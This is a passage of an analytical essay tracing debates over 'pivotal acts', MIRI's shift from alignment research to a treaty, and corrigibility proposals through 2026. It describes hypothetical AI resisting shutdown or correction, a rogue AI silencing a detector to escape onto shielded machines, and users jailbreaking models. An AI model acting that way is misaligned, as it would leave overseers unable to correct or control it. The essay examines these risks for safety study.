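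This is a prediction about how institutions behave, and Critch had no example to test it on. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the view he was criticising.

He also disputes the reasoning behind the plan. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets unsafe projects continue, one of them probably will. But he denies that the first company with a safe AGI must therefore destroy its rivals' hardware. He argues that the company will develop other surprising capabilities first, and can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger and who can then help to regulate AI. Critch even favours developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies are not the ones planning to use them.

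John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered Critch with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly. People have demonstrated its dangers and proposed plenty of rules, he argued, and the world still has not banned it. He asked why a demonstration of frightening AI would work any better. This is a good reply to Critch's hopes for regulation, though it rests on one case, and governments have done better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It does not address Critch's claim about institutions. A discussion titled *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* separates the two questions, noting that regulating AI might be close to impossible and that it might still be harmful for a company to plan a pivotal act.

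In June 2022, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, in which many states and companies could each contribute part of a large change, so that no single institution imposes it on everyone else. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. Critch admits that this would require solving a great many coordination problems.

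Yudkowsky asked how the operators would monitor every computer in the world and what they would do to countries that refused. He suspected the proposal sounded gentler than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer.

The commenters then disagreed about whether such a network could be secure. One argued that engineers can make computers practically impossible to hack by fixing their code permanently and having several processors vote on every result. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI could not be that simple, because it would have to analyse huge amounts of untrusted data and accept software updates. A clever AI might silence the alarm long enough to move to shielded machines. A false alarm could mean firing a weapon into China or Russia. These are serious problems for Critch's example, but a company that melted the world's GPUs and then had to search for hidden ones would face many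 of them too.

Replying to Critch in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss, because if one turns out to be necessary, people will do it worse for never having thought it through. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer". When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did more harm. Similarly, a cautious AGI project that holds back is less likely to cause a disaster itself but may leave the world more exposed to a careless project.

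His own preferred act is closer to Arbital's uploads. Thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers could monitor AGI projects and intervene only where necessary, without destroying property on a large scale. This addresses some of the fear Critch describes, but rivals would still have to trust whoever ran the copies.

### Christiano's many smaller contributions

Christiano doubted that any single act was needed. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argued that aligned AI systems could lower the risk in several ways at once. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and take up the resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. He thought the search for pivotal acts gave people an unrealistic picture of what AI companies should do.

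Simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. If twenty independent measures each remove 5% of the remaining risk, together they leave about 36% of the original risk (0.95²⁰), yet none of them would be pivotal by Arbital's definition. A commenter who agreed with him compared this to a nuclear power plant, where most of the safety comes from many layers of protection, even if a heroic team of firefighters could occasionally prevent a disaster.

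But the danger recurs every year. A 2% annual chance of catastrophe adds up to about 87% over a century, and halving it to 1% a year still leaves about 63%. Small contributions therefore have to end the acute risk period eventually or keep shrinking the risk towards zero. Bensinger made a similar point when he compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock. He thought a good outcome required certain events that general improvement might never produce.

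Christiano's last contribution is the one that could end the danger, since a new unaligned AI could seize little in a world full of capable, aligned AI systems. A comment on *AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment* adds that even if some technology let a small group destroy everyone, a much larger civilisation with trustworthy AI would discover it first and could enforce a ban. On this view, people think a pivotal act is necessary because they expect AI to become dangerous long before anyone can trust it to grow that powerful. Christiano was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about that, as he had been in their 2016 exchange about genies.

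### Cederborg's objection: time pressure from inside

Thomas Cederborg argued in an October 2024 post, listed on LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page, that even a successful pivotal act might provide less time than it seems to. Removing every competitor ends the pressure from outside, but whoever then controls the AI may still face "internal time pressure" to launch a sovereign quickly.

In a scenario he added later, a man called Dave launches a limited AI with the approval of the UN Security Council. The AI permanently stops all rival projects and guarantees that the sovereign's designers will succeed in giving it whatever goal they choose. They still have to choose in a hurry, and one candidate has an unnoticed flaw. That candidate adds up everyone's preferences after rescaling them to have the same variance, which produces an AI that gently reduces both suffering and the population. People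 live happily for centuries and then choose not to go on. Humanity dies out within a few dozen generations, without anyone minding by then.

Cederborg assumes the internal pressure in this scenario, so the scenario shows the harm haste could do but not how likely haste is. Running the designers as fast uploads might not help much either, because any quarrel among them would speed up too.

The replies were mostly about terminology. Cederborg's original title said that a "Pivotal Act AI" might not buy a lot of time, and Wentworth objected that an act which doesn't buy ample time is not pivotal. Martin Randall pointed out that Arbital counts the fifty uploads as pivotal even though they might fail. Cederborg changed the title anyway, because he had not meant to imply that launching the AI was good. His argument applies most directly to MIRI's list, where ending the acute risk period is supposed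 to make a stable period possible. The trustworthy leadership that MIRI required in step 7 would have to last well beyond the act, for as long as the people in charge needed to choose a goal.

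## How MIRI gave up the plan, and which parts survive (2022 to 2026)

By June 2022, when Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, he no longer expected anyone to succeed in building a safe task AGI, even by a low standard. He would have accepted an AGI that carried out one pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not require a proof of safety or a machine that shared people's exact values.

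He didn't think alignment was impossible in principle either. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he wrote, researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared the missing knowledge to the discovery that neural networks work far better with a very simple function, max(*x*, 0), than with the sigmoid, the complicated and fragile function most of them had used for decades. Yudkowsky expected the makers of the first AGI to have only the equivalent of sigmoids. He also expected them to get only one chance, because a misaligned AGI at a dangerous level of intelligence would kill everyone.

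### Why neither kind of AGI looked feasible

Yudkowsky thought that no AI weak enough to be safe could carry out a pivotal act, for two reasons. If an act required no dangerous thinking, people could already do it without AI, and they couldn't check a plan before using it if it relied on things only the AI had worked out. The second reason is also an objection to Arbital's requirement that the user confirm a plan is acceptable before relying on it.

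The first reason is less convincing. AI might achieve something new by doing a huge amount of ordinary work very fast, even if people could do each step themselves. Yudkowsky's usual answer to such suggestions was that a careless competitor would still destroy the world six months later. That may be true of every suggestion he had heard, but it doesn't prove that no better one exists.

He also doubted that designers could confine an AI's abilities. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever drives one will drive the other. The behaviorist genie depends on such a limit, since it was supposed to know a lot about materials and very little about minds. But materials and minds have less in common than red and blue cars do, so the example doesn't rule the genie out.

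Yudkowsky thought a CEV sovereign was far too complicated to get right on the first attempt. He considered a corrigible AGI a little more promising but still "lethally unworkable", because almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to resist correction. He compared training it to accept correction with teaching a system arithmetic and then insisting that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn the exception for the problems it was trained on and drop it everywhere else. MIRI's attempts to design a corrigible agent, including utility indifference, had failed.

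Developers would also have to train the AGI while its mistakes were still survivable, and hope the training held once they no longer were. They couldn't teach it to burn the world's GPUs by letting it fail a thousand times. Yudkowsky's precedent for training that doesn't hold is evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes and produced a species that invented contraception. He acknowledged that this is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence. The failure is therefore possible, but one case is weak evidence of how often it would happen to developers who can test and adjust their systems.

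### The strawberry test

For years Yudkowsky had used one example to explain how much of the alignment problem a limited task already contains. In MIRI's transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he describes an AI that has to make two strawberries identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and put them on a plate. The AI would have to invent new biotechnology, but the task raises no deep moral question. He thought doing this "without destroying the whole damned universe" was 90% of the work of alignment, if not 99%.

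The test resembles the order to paint the world's cars pink. Copying the cells requires real ability, and getting strawberries rather than something else shows that the makers can direct the AI. The AI must then do nothing more. An AI that cared only about the strawberries could improve its chances of success by building other superintelligences to help, preventing anyone from shutting it down, or surrounding the plate with giant fortresses.

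One critic pointed out that about 1.8 people die every second. An AI that cared about people might refuse to stand by after copying a strawberry, so it could fail the test because its values were good. This is a fair objection to the strawberry test as a measure of alignment in general, but it matters less for a task AGI, which is supposed to carry out its order and leave such decisions to its users.

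In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, participants debated whether "strawberry alignment" should come before CEV. One wanted researchers to work out the theory of CEV before AGI arrived, and to spread it widely, because he didn't trust any small group to hold a limited superintelligence for years without misusing it. Another replied that CEV might take decades of experience with working AGIs, and that strawberry alignment would give people the option of waiting, while still letting them go ahead with CEV at once if it turned out to be easy. This is a good argument for having the option, but it does little to answer the worry about who would hold the power in the meantime.

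### From research to a treaty

MIRI's own research had stalled before *AGI Ruin* appeared. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In January 2024 his successor, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood it far better.

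Bourgon explained that until recently MIRI had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, as in its 2017 strategy. It had since lost confidence that anyone would solve the technical problems in time. After ChatGPT was released, the public and policymakers had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. He still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work. If governments were not ready for a moratorium, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to impose one later. A colleague disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

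In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that countries must therefore stop the race to build it. MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty alongside the book. For 2026 MIRI expected to spend more on outreach ($3.2 million) than on research ($2.3 million), even though the research category now includes most of its governance work.

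Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, objected that MIRI's argument had hardly changed since 2008, when Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks. She thought modern systems might be less alien than he had imagined because they learn from human writing. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, answered that the argument had never depended on how AI works inside. He thought neural networks make matters worse because developers grow them through training and don't understand the result. Because the argument doesn't depend on AI's inner workings, MIRI's conclusion survived the change in technology, but for the same reason decades of progress in AI have provided few tests of it.

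Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment. They would first enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. Arbital had listed intelligence enhancement as a possible pivotal act, and its fifty uploaded researchers are one example. But on Arbital a limited AGI made the uploads possible, and now people would have to enhance intelligence without one while a treaty held AI back. Some readers of the 2024 announcement thought uploading was many decades away. Another feared that even the kindest person, running as a superintelligent upload for millions of subjective years, might destroy humanity by accident.

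### What the plan had been

Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argued that MIRI's earlier plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. Dai had been telling MIRI so since 2004. He mainly criticized the plan, from about 2013, to build a sovereign. He argued that a small team would have relied on its own disputed moral philosophy and could never have been sure of finding every hidden safety problem, so it would have been either too cautious to launch the AI or reckless to do so. He also argued that success would have given a few people enormous power without the world's consent, and that the plan encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

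Dai thought most of this applied to the task AGI too, and added that nobody had found a good task for it and that burning GPUs was not one. Yudkowsky has said he has a better act in mind but has not disclosed it. Dai suspected it had similar problems.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that the plan's supporters had always known it was very bad but thought the alternatives were worse. He also doubted that Demis Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, and guessed that Hassabis never expected MIRI to build anything powerful. Dai's alternative was to create more geniuses through cloning or embryo selection, and to delay AI until they grew up. Byrnes objected that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so more of them might only bring disaster sooner. His objection also applies to Yudkowsky's hopes for enhanced humans, unless AI development halts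 first.

Another commenter would have supported the plan if its authors had a real solution, had checked it repeatedly, and had settled fairly who would govern the result. Dai answered that in cryptography, experts have published security proofs for widely used systems, the whole field has examined them, and years later somebody has found a wrong assumption. A small team working quickly and in secret would be more likely to miss such a mistake. Arbital had used cryptography to teach newcomers to distrust their own designs, and the lesson applies equally to MIRI.

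The commenters also disagreed about whether MIRI had meant to build the AGI itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. As he understood it, they wanted to make technical progress, create a public research field and improve the judgment of important decision-makers. Jessica Taylor, who devised the quantilizer, remembered discussions at MIRI about acts such as melting all GPUs. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told that a pivotal act had to be much bigger. She was unsure how large a role MIRI expected to play. Another commenter recalled a deliberate switch, in about 2016, from a CEV sovereign to a minimal AI for science and engineering.

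Bensinger wrote in 2017 that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. Most of these recollections are compatible with that, but they don't prove it, because MIRI then kept much of its research confidential for several years. Habryka himself found it plausible that more of the work during those years aimed at building an aligned AI.

Habryka also observed that MIRI is still pursuing a pivotal act, namely an international ban on AI. The ban would fit Arbital's definition if it lasted long enough to change humanity's long-run prospects. MIRI gave up on having an AGI perform the act and now wants governments to do it.

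### Following instructions, or only accepting correction

Other researchers have kept the idea of an obedient first AGI without making everything depend on one pivotal act. Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, proposed making an AGI's central goal to follow its users' instructions. It would learn what people usually mean by what they say, and check with them before doing anything consequential. Herd compares it to a good employee. Told to sell more of one product, the employee doesn't do it at the expense of another, and even when certain that the boss longs for a holiday, asks before clearing the boss's calendar. In this respect Herd's AGI is closer to Yudkowsky's genie than to Christiano's agents, which were meant to predict most instructions.

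Herd's argument relies on months or years passing between AI of roughly human ability and superintelligence. In that time the operators could tell the AGI to be honest, ask how it would interpret various orders, and shut it down and redesign it if they disliked the answers. An AGI that was only roughly obedient could then help correct itself. Herd accepts that this approach would fail if the AGI deceived its operators from the start, and that a sudden jump in ability might leave them no time.

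A year later Herd thought developers were more likely to try the approach, but that it would be harder than he had expected. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he notes that an AI trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that instruction. Developers could make the AI care most about the next instruction, but then it would have a reason to avoid being switched off. He proposes ranking the AI's priorities: first shut down when told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the latest one. He thinks this feels like "a clumsy hack". MIRI's work on shutdown gives some reason for caution, because each repair there also tended to create a new incentive.

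Even a perfectly obedient AGI would be only as safe as the people instructing it. Users can already "jailbreak" language models, tricking them into obeying requests they should refuse. As more people control AGIs, it also becomes more likely that somebody will give a disastrous order. A commenter on Herd's follow-up argued that training a model to refuse certain requests only gives it a reflex, and that to handle unfamiliar requests it would have to understand human values well enough to weigh the harm to other people. Arbital had accepted a similar moral hazard for its task AGI, but it assumed a single project that would soon end the race.

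Max Harms would make corrigibility the AI's only goal, whereas developers currently train models to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. An AI with several goals may have a reason to protect some of them from correction, and if it has a lasting memory, it may reinterpret them in unintended ways. An AI that wanted only to remain correctable would have no other goal to protect. Herd thinks this is probably a better target than his own, but doubts that developers will give up their current mixture for it. An AI with this single goal would also have no moral values that could lead it to refuse a monstrous order. And if Yudkowsky is right about 222 + 222, the goal might still break down as the AI became more capable.

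### Carlsmith's larger definition

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on "full-blown superintelligences", which the minimality principle was meant to avoid building first. He counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent agents, prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, and gain the main benefits of superintelligence, partly through those agents' work. Locking a superintelligence in a box and never using it would be safe but would give up the benefits.

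Carlsmith considered a definition based on the strawberry test, in which an AGI performs an impressive feat with less than a 50% chance of killing everyone. He set it aside because it describes safe access to the smallest useful capability, which somebody would then have to use to make the world safer, and he wanted to know what solving more of the whole problem would involve. He also rejected the opposite extreme, an AI that people would trust with unlimited power. Under his definition, a superintelligence doesn't need to share human values as long as people can control it and get useful work from it.

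MIRI's definition requires less of the AI, but it relies on a pivotal act and a stable period afterwards to compensate. Carlsmith's definition requires neither, but the methods have to work on much more powerful machines. He does think that large numbers of fast AI systems, each only somewhat smarter than people, might provide many of the benefits at less risk. This is close to the minimality principle, applied to a whole economy instead of one emergency.

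### Practice and argument in late 2026

Leading AI models in late 2026 often work as a task AGI would, by carrying out a person's limited order and then stopping. But Arbital wanted the least capable AI that could do one necessary job, and companies try to make each model good at as many things as possible. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, handle office email and have also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

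Anthropic says that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, which is part of what MIRI meant by corrigibility. Yudkowsky predicted that such training would fail at higher levels of ability, so good behaviour in current models is encouraging but can't yet refute him.

Anthropic's statement came during a public argument about handing decisions to AI. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026), Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both favoured keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender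 human free will. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. This is much like Bostrom's distinction between a sovereign and a genie, although Amodei was answering a political question about who should rule. Even if everyone agreed with him, developers would still need to know how to build a highly capable machine that stays within its task.

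In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes the general pause that MIRI wants. His proposal would give people more time to study each model but would not by itself end the acute risk period, because development would resume after every wait.

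David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead competing AI efforts, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Rivals agreeing to legal limits is closer to Critch's idea of a pivotal process than to one company using its AGI to stop the others.
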